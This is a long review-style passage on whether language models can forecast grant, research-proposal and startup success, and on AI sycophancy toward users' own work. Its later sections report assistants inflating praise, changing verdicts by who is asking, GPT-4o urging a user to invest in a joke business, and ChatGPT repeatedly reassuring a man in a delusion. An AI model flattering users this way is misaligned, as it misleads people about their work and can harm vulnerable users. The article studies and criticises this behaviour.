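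Almost every model scored the applications higher than the human reviewers did, and in a narrower band. Gemma's averages for the four calls were 0.3 to 0.8 points above the reviewers' on a six-point scale. This is much less inflation than most open models showed on conference papers. One likely reason is that the reviewers already gave the applications an average of 4.1 to 4.4, which left the models less room to go higher. The standard deviation of Gemma's scores was about 0.3 points, compared with more than 0.8 for the reviewers, although averaging ten scores accounts for some of the narrowing.

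The study can't show how likely a proposal with a given score is to be funded, because the researchers had neither the panels' final scores nor the funding decisions. Panels agree on a final score for each shortlisted proposal at their meeting, and the funder then pays for as many as its budget allows. The researchers measured agreement with expert opinion at an earlier stage, and the earlier evidence on grant review showed that this opinion is unreliable.

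### Do the models read the plan?

A study of older proposals raises doubts about what the models base their scores on. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) scanned 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994 and had six open models score each one on the original scales for the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence. The instructions repeatedly mentioned the year so that the models wouldn't mark down the science for being out of date.

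The models' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores. The highest correlation was 0.33, from Gemma 3 27B reading only the titles and summaries. Thelwall and colleagues report 0.24 for Gemma with the full texts. With only 142 proposals, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.16 in either direction, so this difference may be due to chance. But none of the models clearly gained from reading the rest of the proposal. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are pattern-based guesses, not meaningful evaluations. The models may have learned which topics and methods experts tend to favor, and a summary is enough to identify a proposal's topic and methods.

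An applicant's high score may therefore reflect the proposal's subject more than whether the experiments would work. The finding comes from medium-sized models, though, and stronger ones may make better use of the full text.

Two panels had both scored 26 of the Swedish proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.62, about twice as high as Gemma's best result. With so few proposals, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. The panels also had information that the models lacked, because the researchers had removed the applicants' personal details before the models saw the proposals. Fellowships depend partly on who the applicant is, and in a field as small as Swedish medical research, reviewers could have known the applicants or their laboratories.

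Funding results in the training data could have helped the models, since funded researchers often mention their fellowships on their CVs and in papers. Sandström and Thelwall think this is unlikely to matter, because language models rarely retain even basic facts about individual journal articles. The correlations are also too low for the models to have memorized many of the results.

Results vary widely between settings. Thelwall and colleagues cite a study of proposals to use equipment at a physics facility, where AI scores correlated with expert scores at between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the year and the tool. These proposals are specialized, so the higher correlations may not hold for ordinary grants.

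### Screening out weak proposals

At least one funder already uses language models to help decide which proposals get a full review. Sandström and Thelwall describe the system, which the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain tried on biomedical proposals. Two human experts quickly check the proposals with the lowest AI scores. If both also consider a proposal weak, the foundation rejects it without the usual three detailed reviews. The system has slightly reduced the number of reviews.

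The human check is important when AI scores are as weak as those in the UK study. If a funder automatically rejected the fifth of proposals with the lowest Gemma scores, it would reject about 11% of the proposals that reviewers would have placed in the top quarter, assuming bell curves and a correlation of 0.26. Random rejection would eliminate 20% of them, so the scores help, but few funders would accept losing 11%. Under the foundation's rule, a strong proposal would be lost only if two experts also misjudged it.

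AI scores for conference papers were better at spotting weak work than at choosing among strong work. The UK study's correlations with reviewers cover the whole range of proposals, so they don't show whether the same was true of Gemma.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest other limited uses, such as replacing one of the first-round reviewers or replacing a lottery where a funder already uses one. They oppose replacing all the experts because humans may respond faster to a new problem, such as an emerging virus, or notice that a field needs to support promising young researchers. Applicants might also start tailoring their proposals to the AI. These arguments are about the effects of relying on AI scores, and they apply even if the scores become more accurate.

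### Stronger models and research proposals

The models in the grant studies are much weaker than the ones most people use now. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested stronger models on a related task, predicting which of two proposals for AI safety research (research on preventing harm from AI systems) an experienced researcher would prefer. The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

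Both figures depend on how the team selected the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, each describing a research problem. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussions, when two researchers compared the same two proposals, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

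The final test therefore includes only the 92 pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared those preferences with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. A stricter comparison, using only the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, gave an estimate of 83%. The gap between the best model and the experts was therefore measured only on clear-cut cases. On a typical pair, one expert's initial opinion would have predicted another's little better than a coin toss.

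The 60% is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average, because there were so many models and so few pairs. Fable 5 has other evidence in its favor. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more before answering, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. It also chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts.

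Fable 5 did far worse on the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same prompt. If the overall figure comes from the same test conditions, the model got only about a quarter of them right. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on that. Hiding the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. An applicant who pastes in a funder's call along with a draft might likewise get a verdict on how well the draft fits the call rather than on how good the research is.

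Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Anyone who asks an assistant to choose between two drafts can check for this by asking again with the order reversed.

A model can match these ten researchers' judgments and still be wrong. About 23% of their disagreements came from different expectations of how AI systems or techniques would behave, and another 21% from how they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal. Each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. One model also wrote all the proposals, which then went through several rounds of filtering, so they may have differed less from one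 another than real applications do.

Forecasts about experiments can be checked against results rather than opinions. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents read a recent paper, proposed follow-up experiments and forecast the results. Their forecasts were more accurate than a base rate but not measurably better than those of the same model acting as a judge, so the agents' own reading and searching seem to have added little.

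Judging which proposals a panel will like also seems to be a different skill from doing research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing models needed to make progress on eight open-ended problems in AI research by designing experiments and interpreting the results. The best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Baig and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5, but Opus 5, from the same family, scored near chance on their test.

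### Startup founders

For startups, researchers can use what happened to the company instead of judges' opinions. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) contains the profiles of 9,000 founders, most of them in the US, who started companies between 2010 and 2018. A founder counts as successful if the company sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million. By this definition, 810 of the founders (9%) succeeded, compared with about 1.9% among all comparable startups.

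The models read a short anonymous summary of the founder's education, earlier jobs and previous company sales, along with the startup's industry, but no business plan. They then predicted whether the founder would succeed. Chen and colleagues report each model's precision (the share of its picks who succeeded) and recall (the share of the successful founders it picked). The last column of the table uses the earlier odds formula to adjust precision to the real success rate.

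| Model | Founders picked, out of 9,000 | Precision | Recall | Precision at a 1.9% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42 | 59% | 3% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 64 | 54% | 4% | 19% |
| o3 | 134 | 42% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 449 | 29% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 2,800 | 17% | 59% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 4,400 | 13% | 69% | 3% |

The models differ widely in how often they predict success. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked about half of all the founders, more than five times as many as succeeded, so its picks are weak evidence that a founder will succeed. GPT-5 picked only 64 founders, although 810 succeeded, so founders it rejects have little reason to be discouraged. The same is true of DeepSeek-V3, because 8.8% of the founders it rejected succeeded, almost exactly the base rate.

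But the models may be much closer in their ability to rank founders. A rough estimate puts the AUROCs of all nine models in the study between about 0.65 and 0.76. It assumes that each model had a hidden score for every founder, that those scores followed bell curves, and that the model said "yes" above some threshold. If those assumptions hold, much of the difference in precision came from where each model set its threshold. Asking the models for probabilities would have shown how well each one ranked founders. It would also have shown whether the models were calibrated, which yes-or-no answers can't.

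### Do the models beat professional investors?

Chen and colleagues conclude that several of the models outperform human experts. They put the success rate of leading venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, at 5.6%, and that of Y Combinator, a program that funds and trains new startups, at 3.2%. To compare investors with the models, they scaled up the investors' rates in proportion to the benchmark's higher success rate. This puts the leading firms at about 26%, slightly below GPT-4o's 29%. The odds formula is more accurate than proportional scaling and more favorable to the models. It puts the firms at about 23% on the benchmark. Applied in reverse, it puts GPT-4o at 7% in the real world, compared with the firms' 5.6%.

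However, the formula works only if the benchmark's failures resemble real failures, and they probably don't. The benchmark counts a company as a failure if it raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and then had no sale, stock market listing or substantial further funding within eight years. A company that raised $50 million and sold for $100 million seems to belong to neither group. Founders of such companies probably resemble the founders of big successes more than the founders of outright failures do, so including them would lower the models' precision. Leaving out middling cases also made AI scores for conference papers look better.

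Investors also face a different task, because they choose only among startups that come to them and will accept their money, and they compete for the best ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and the problem with proportional scaling, and warn against applying their figures directly to real investing.

They also have an interest in the result. Six of Chen's nine co-authors also co-wrote *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (Kumar, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for picking successful startups and lists their affiliation as Vela Research.

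### Recognizing the founder

Leakage is a serious risk in this kind of study because many successful founders are famous. Chen and colleagues guarded against it more carefully than most. They removed names, companies, places and dates, then asked models to identify 300 successful founders from what was left. Without web search, DeepSeek-R1 identified 1.3% of them, down from 17% before these details were removed. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro still identified 15%, down from 77%.

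Chen and colleagues also tested two models on profiles that hid the founder's name but kept the other details. GPT-4o's precision rose from 29% to 46%, and o3 found 21% of the successful founders instead of 7%. The fuller profiles also contained more legitimate information, but the researchers suspect that most of the improvement came from the models recognizing the founders. Startup forecasts based on ordinary profiles could therefore look far more accurate than they would be for founders whose companies have no history yet.

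Even the small remaining leakage could matter for the most selective models. DeepSeek-V3 picked only 24 of the 810 successful founders. If it could recognize 1.3% of the 810, as DeepSeek-R1 did, that would be about ten people, enough to account for a good part of its precision. On a different sample, o3 identified 4.3% of founders, not far below its recall of 7%. Chen and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning for one part of the data and found no sign that the models had named anyone, but a model might partly recognize a profile without writing down a name.

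Kumar and colleagues report much better results for their system, but it is harder to trust. A language model converts each founder's profile into 63 features, such as how closely the founder's skills match the startup's field. Conventional statistical models, trained on 8,659 founders with known outcomes, then combine these features with the startup's description to predict how much money it will raise and whether it will succeed. On 2,166 other founders, the system's precision was about 82%, or 10.3 times the base rate, and its recall was 36%. At a real-world success rate of 1.9%, its precision would be about 50%, roughly nine times the rate for leading investors.

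The paper describes no attempt to anonymize the founders or to limit the profiles to information available when the company began. The system also predicted each startup's total funding, which is part of the definition of success, with an average error below 4%. If that refers to dollars, it is hard to believe for a forecast made when a company begins. When the researchers removed the features that came from the language model, precision fell from 10.4 to 4.6 times the base rate. They credit the model's understanding of the profiles, but information in its training data about what became of the founders could have the same effect. Removing the written description of the startup, the input closest to a business plan, lowered precision only to 8.7 times the base rate.

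## Do AI assistants overpraise work because it is the user's own?

Assistants released in 2023 gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to have written it. Current assistants still overpraise users in some kinds of conversation, but there is less evidence about how much of that praise depends on who made the work.

The studies of conference papers measured general leniency, which raises scores no matter who is asking. An assistant may inflate scores further when the user is the author. Suppose human reviewers give a paper 4 out of 10, a model acting as a reviewer gives it 6, and the same model gives it 6.5 when the user says "I wrote this". General leniency then accounts for 2 points of the inflation and ownership for another half point.

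Recalibration can correct both, but only if the past scores came from the same kind of request. On AIPR's scale for machine learning papers, a score of 65 meant about a 12% chance of acceptance at ICLR, and 68 meant about 33%. If claiming authorship raised a paper's score from 65 to 68, an author who looked up that score in a table built from neutral requests would overestimate the paper's chances almost threefold.

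### Changing only the author

Researchers can isolate the effect of ownership by submitting the same text several times and changing only whose work the user says it is, a method called ownership framing. The text's quality and the model's general leniency stay the same, so they can't explain any difference between the responses.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran this test on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. (This is a different Sharma from the one who studied AI-assisted conference reviews.) The team asked for comments on solutions to math problems, arguments and poems, first with no hint of the user's opinion and then with one added sentence, such as "I wrote the poem", "I did not write the poem", "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem".

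GPT-4 then judged whether each new reply was more positive than the first one. The share of texts for which it was is the feedback positivity. The overall measure is a difference, averaged over the three kinds of text:

feedback sycophancy = positivity when the user seems to favor the text − positivity when the user seems not to

The assistants were often more positive when users said they had written or liked the text, and more negative when users said they disliked it. The test included feedback on math solutions, even though their correctness doesn't depend on who wrote them.

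The measure counts how often feedback became warmer, not by how much. An assistant that added one kind sentence to every reply would score high even if its criticisms stayed the same. Some of the added warmth may be politeness, as when a teacher speaks gently to a student without raising the grade. An author who wants a forecast needs to know whether the assistant's judgment of the work changed, but the assistants in this experiment weren't asked for a score or a chance of acceptance.

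A request that doesn't say who wrote the work may not be neutral either. People often paste in their own work without saying so, and a model may respond as if the work is the user's. Adding "I wrote this" would then change little, and the effect of ownership would appear mainly as less favorable feedback after "I did not write this".

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) notes that labeling a work as AI-made changes how people receive it, even when the content is identical. An experiment on whether assistants favor the user's own work should therefore compare "I wrote this" with "another person wrote this." Comparing it with "an AI wrote this" would mix the effect of ownership with the effect of the AI label.

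### Tests on newer models

Syco-bench, a public benchmark, includes a test of "attribution bias," which is how much more a model favors an idea when the user claims it than when it belongs to someone else. Its other three tests measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position toward the user's, and goes along with the user's delusions. The benchmark runs the tests on each model with and without the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every conversation on its website.

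Models differed substantially on each test, but a model's result on one test was only weakly related to its results on the others, so a model that resists a user's false claims may still favor the user's ideas. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar split in open models. When users asked for advice, the models accepted the user's framing of the situation at least 93% of the time in every condition tested, but their rate of positive feedback on arguments and poems never exceeded 64%.

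Other recent work varies the user's position rather than who wrote a text. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models defer more to an opinion stated in the first person than to one attributed to a third person. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, described moral conflicts to 11 models from each side in turn. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong. The facts were the same, so the models' judgment depended on who was asking. The same models would probably also favor users who asked about their own manuscripts, but the study didn't test that.

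One novelist reports much larger swings on fiction in *When Evaluating Literary Fiction, Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"*. The novelist asked models to grade writing from 0 (slush pile) to 100 (canonical) and told them that the user had published the text's author 14 times. Changing "published" to "rejected" could lower the grade by 20 to 60 points. Google's Gemini 3 gave the novelist's own 450,000-word novel 87 when the prompt mentioned no history, and 35 when it mentioned 14 rejections of the author's other work.

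This is an anecdote, and the writer doesn't say how much the grades vary when the prompt stays the same. The prompts also varied the author's track record rather than whether the user wrote the book. Fourteen rejections are some evidence about a novelist, so a sensible editor might also expect less from the book, but hardly 52 points less after reading all of it. The writer suspects that the models treated the rejections as a hint about the answer the user wanted. If so, the cause is the same as in the ownership experiments, and a user who hints at disappointment may get an overly harsh verdict.

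### When is praise excessive?

Ownership experiments show whether an assistant's praise depends on whose work it is, but not whether the work deserved that praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a measure called SyPr, which compares the praise in a reply with the praise the user's contribution warranted.

First, a language model labels each sentence of the reply as praise or not. It sorts the praise by target, t, into praise of the person ("you're brilliant"), the process ("you thought this through carefully") and the outcome ("that's a strong argument"). It also rates the intensity, m, of each piece of praise from 0 to 1. The observed praise for each target is the sum of the intensities:

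Pₜ = Σ mᵢ, over the sentences with target t

The warranted praise depends on the quality of the contribution, V, and the user's expected ability, E, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

Wₜ = αₜ × σ(βₜ₀ + βₜ₁ × (V − E))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constants α and β set how generous the standard is. A correct sum from a five-year-old warrants more praise than the same sum from an engineer. The excess is whatever praise is left over, and the final score adds up the three targets with weights λ:

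Xₜ = max(0, Pₜ − Wₜ)

SyPr = Σ λₜ × Xₜ

Suppose a reply contains two pieces of outcome praise with intensities of 0.3 and 0.8, so P is 1.1. With invented constants of α = 2, β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 3, if the user's argument has a quality of 0.4 and the expected ability is 0.6, the warranted praise is 0.34 and the excess is 0.76. If the argument's quality were 0.9, the excess for the same praise would be only 0.15.

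Two members of Vennemeyer's team labeled the praise in 1,000 replies as warranted or excessive, and the team fitted the constants to part of those labels. They then applied SyPr to four models in six settings. School math, chemistry and economics had correct answers. The other three settings were moral reasoning and two kinds of empty but profound-sounding statements, philosophical and corporate. Some of the user messages ended with "What do you think?"

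| Model | Excessive praise, all replies | Moral reasoning | Without "What do you think?" | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 53.9% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 41.9% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | – | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 67.7% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The GPT-5.4 figures are inconsistent. Half of the messages ended with the question, so the last two columns should average to the overall rate. They do for the other three models, but for GPT-5.4 they average 11.2%, not the reported 15.1%. The table is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.4 overpraises more often than Claude.

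The differences between settings are much larger. Claude's rate was 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions, compared with 41.9% on moral reasoning. A paper, business plan or story has no answer key, so judging one is probably more like moral reasoning than like solving a chemistry problem. But the test used short conversations, and a model reading a full manuscript may behave differently.

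Praise for insight, such as calling an idea original or nuanced, was the most likely to be excessive. It appeared in 19.5% to 44.0% of replies, depending on the model, and was excessive in 17.2% to 43.0% of replies. Praise for achievement appeared in 13.0% to 22.9% of replies but was excessive in only 4.2% to 5.0%. Excessive praise for insight is bad for authors because reviewers often reject competent work for having too little new in it.

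Praise also varied too little with merit. Between the tenth of conversations that warranted the least praise and the tenth that warranted the most, GPT-5.4's average observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87, while warranted praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12. These figures somewhat exaggerate the mismatch, because SyPr treats any praise below the warranted level as zero excess, so the labels barely constrain how high that level should go. But the narrow range of observed praise doesn't depend on how high the warranted level is set, and it resembles the narrow range of AI scores for papers.

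### Do people agree with the measure?

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested SyPr on labeled replies they had not used to fit it. It detected excessive praise with an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.700 for GPT-5.4 when asked to judge the same replies directly.

The researchers who designed the measure also wrote those labels, so a check by outsiders is more informative. Two teachers with more than 30 years of classroom experience labeled replies after seeing only a definition of praise. SyPr's AUROC against their labels was 0.843, compared with 0.699 for GPT-5.4. People broadly recognize excessive praise but disagree about where it begins. The teachers' agreement with each other was moderate (kappa 0.58), and their average agreement with the researchers was lower (0.45).

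Claude's rate of excessive praise also varies less between settings when it is measured with the researchers' own labels. By their count, the rate was 29.6% on moral reasoning, 3.8% on economics and 5.7% on chemistry. The moral reasoning rate is therefore about eight times the economics rate, compared with more than thirty times by SyPr's count.

SyPr doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, because the contribution always came from the user. The same models might have praised a stranger's moral reasoning just as much. SyPr also doesn't test forecasts of outcomes. A reply without compliments could score zero even if it gave a hopeless manuscript an 80% chance of acceptance.

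### How training produces praise

Developers commonly train assistants on human approval. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict those choices, and adjust the assistant so that its replies get higher predicted ratings. If people tend to prefer agreeable replies, the reward model learns to rate those replies higher, and the assistant learns to produce them.

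Sharma and colleagues looked for this tendency in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 describe how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the reply matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢ × φᵢ)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the weight people seem to give that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a large preference model did. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply people chose, though they also favored truthful replies.

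No single feature changed the chance of winning a comparison by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can turn a small preference into a strong habit. In a common version of the method, the developer penalizes the assistant for drifting from its original behavior. If two kinds of reply are otherwise equally good, ideal training changes the odds of giving the warmer kind as follows:

new odds = old odds × [w/(1 − w)]^(1/β)

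Here w is the share of comparisons that the warmer reply wins, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose an assistant initially gives the warmer reply half the time, that reply wins 56% of comparisons, and β is 0.1. The odds of giving the warmer reply increase about elevenfold, so the assistant ends up giving it 92% of the time.

Real training is less simple because it rewards many qualities at once. When Sharma and colleagues tracked Claude 2 through this stage, its feedback depended more and more on whether the user seemed to like the text. But some sycophancy was present before the stage began, so earlier training on ordinary writing and example conversations probably contributed too. In another test, they used Claude 2's preference model to choose the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model. When there were more replies to choose from, the chosen reply was less likely to adopt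 a user's wrong answer, but a preference model prompted to value truthfulness chose even less sycophantic replies.

Researchers tested whether people could spot false flattery of a belief by having crowd workers compare replies that corrected a misconception with persuasive replies that endorsed it. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, whereas someone rating feedback on their own novel has a stake in the answer and could favor flattery more.

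This process could produce both general leniency and an ownership effect. If most people who ask for feedback are asking about their own work, praising everything earns good ratings even when the assistant can't tell who wrote it. When the user reveals a stake in the work, training rewards the assistant for using that information. But the process doesn't necessarily produce high scores, since some recent commercial models rate papers no higher than human reviewers do.

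### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model praise users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. When one user asked about a joke business that would sell excrement on a stick, the model called the idea genius and encouraged the user to put $30,000 into it, according to examples Willison collected in *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"*.

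OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed account of what made an update to GPT‑4o sycophantic. The company trains its models with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

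The episode fits the account of how approval produces praise, but it wasn't a controlled test. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. A line in the system prompt telling the model to match the user's "vibe" was an early suspected cause, but Willison notes that OpenAI later ruled it out.

OpenAI's checks failed partly because they also relied on approval. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company finished the rollout on April 25, changed the system prompt two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on April 28. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases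 and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### What developers now ask for

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already prohibited this behavior. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the GPT-4o update as an example of a model breaking those rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* reported on an earlier revision, under which an assistant should be "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

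The October 2025 version of OpenAI (2025) includes an example that resembles a test of whether ownership affects scores. A user asks the assistant to score a proof by a student named Mike from 1 to 5, then submits the same proof under the name Maria. The assistant must give both the same score because the name is irrelevant. The example is about discrimination, but the same reasoning would rule out giving a proof a higher score because the user wrote it.

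Anthropic applies a similar standard to Claude's conversations. In a May 2026 passage that Willison quotes, the company describes an automatic classifier that checks for, among other things, "praise proportional to the merit of ideas". The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These conversations were about people's lives, so the 9% rate may not apply to feedback on manuscripts.

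Developers report that newer models are less sycophantic. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic reports a marked improvement over Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Such replies can mislead an author as badly as flattery does, by talking them out of good work.

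In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. GPT-4o followed the rules on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. These scores depend on grading by another OpenAI model, and because the prompts also cover topics such as privacy and writing style, the improvement may have little to do with honest feedback.

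A model with a lower sycophancy score may also praise users' work just as much. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers on the subject. Forty-four covered models that give in to a user's factual or logical errors, and only 12 covered open praise of a user's character, abilities or work. Just one covered subtler favors, such as lowering the standard for a user's work. Model rankings can even reverse from one benchmark to another. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in to wrong objections, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

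Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts. Most considered flattery and unwarranted praise sycophantic, but they disagreed about whether softening feedback or avoiding criticism also counts. A developer could therefore remove an assistant's compliments and pass a sycophancy test, even if the assistant still doesn't tell an author about the flaw that will get the paper rejected.

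## What do inflated or candid verdicts do to the people who receive them?

An inflated verdict can lead people to revise too little, submit too early or spend years on a project with poor prospects. A harsh one can make them abandon work that would have succeeded. Researchers have mostly studied these effects in short tasks that differ a lot from writing a novel or a grant proposal.

### Feedback on a customer email

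In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 198 people write two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors. Each person wrote a first draft alone, then revised it through at least two rounds of feedback from one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline version had no instructions about how agreeable to be. The objective version had instructions to put accuracy first and skip unnecessary praise. The mildly sycophantic version had to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and the strongly sycophantic version could never say that the user was wrong.

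These instructions did change how the model judged people's work. A separate test on arguments, math and poems compared the model's feedback with and without the user claiming to have written the work. If the claim had no effect, feedback would be more positive with it in 50% of comparisons, excluding ties. The figure was 64% for the objective version and about 80% for the other three.

| Version | Average words added to the email | Average gain in quality (0–5 scale) |
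|---|---|---|
| Objective | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.8 | 0.24 |

People who got objective feedback lengthened their emails by about eight more words than people who got the mildly sycophantic baseline feedback, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the final emails did not differ detectably in quality. After accounting for the first drafts, the objective group's emails scored 0.03 points higher, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.18. That interval is wide compared with the roughly 0.3 points that feedback of any kind added, so objective feedback could still have been considerably more or less useful than the baseline.

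The result is weak evidence about novels or grant proposals. All four versions were told to help people improve their drafts, for example by identifying unclear passages and missing points, so even the most flattering version was meant to mention faults. Each email also had three stated requirements that a model could easily check. Almost two-thirds of the participants described their English as advanced, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Another AI model graded the emails. Most importantly, nobody had to decide whether the work was good enough to send or deserved another year of effort, and much of the harm from an inflated verdict on a novel comes from its effect on that decision.

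Naveed and Fain also had 200 other people discuss three policy questions with the same four versions. On average, these participants rated the objective version 3.7 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.5. They were less satisfied with the objective version than with any other, and trusted it less than the baseline. Their confidence in their own opinion fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% of those with the baseline. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so the objective version's low ratings may be a reaction to bluntness. The email study didn't collect such ratings, so it can't show whether people also resent candid feedback on their writing.

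### Why approval makes people more certain

Some large experiments on affirming AI concern personal conflicts rather than creative work. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received endorsement rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's replies higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

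Authors might react similarly, becoming more confident in a manuscript and less willing to change it, but the experiments didn't test this. They also had no neutral condition, because participants in early trials often took neutral replies as approval. So some of the gap may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves rather than endorsement making them overconfident.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly well, because they treat each supportive reply as new evidence when the assistant chose it to fit what they already believed. Suppose a novelist thinks a book has a 10% chance of being published and asks an assistant for five reasons why a publisher might want it. If each reason were independent evidence, twice as likely to exist for a publishable book as for an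 unpublishable one, the five would raise the chance to 78%. But if the assistant can produce five reasons for any book, its reasons provide no evidence, and the chance should still be 10%.

They tested the idea by asking 557 people to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and an AI then gave another example. With GPT-5.1's default behavior, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points. With random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points. With examples chosen to contradict the guess, 14.1% found it, fewer than with random examples, so an assistant that always disagrees may be less useful than one that ignores what the user hopes to hear.

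A number puzzle has low stakes, and the default model may have given matching examples because it interpreted a stated guess as a request for them, not because it was sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths also point out that matching the user's ideas is often right in creative work. A writer may want that when working on a scene, but not when asking for a second opinion on the finished book.

### People who think they have made a discovery

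In May 2025, a Toronto recruiter named Allan Brooks came to believe that he and ChatGPT had found a mathematical theory that could break encryption and make levitation possible. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (Hill and Freedman, 2025) describes how he spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and contacted cybersecurity agencies, while his health, work and family life suffered. Brooks had no history of mental illness. The article reports that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and that it reassured him every time. He stopped believing in the theory only after he consulted another chatbot, Google's Gemini. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), he has since sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT caused his delusion and destroyed his reputation.

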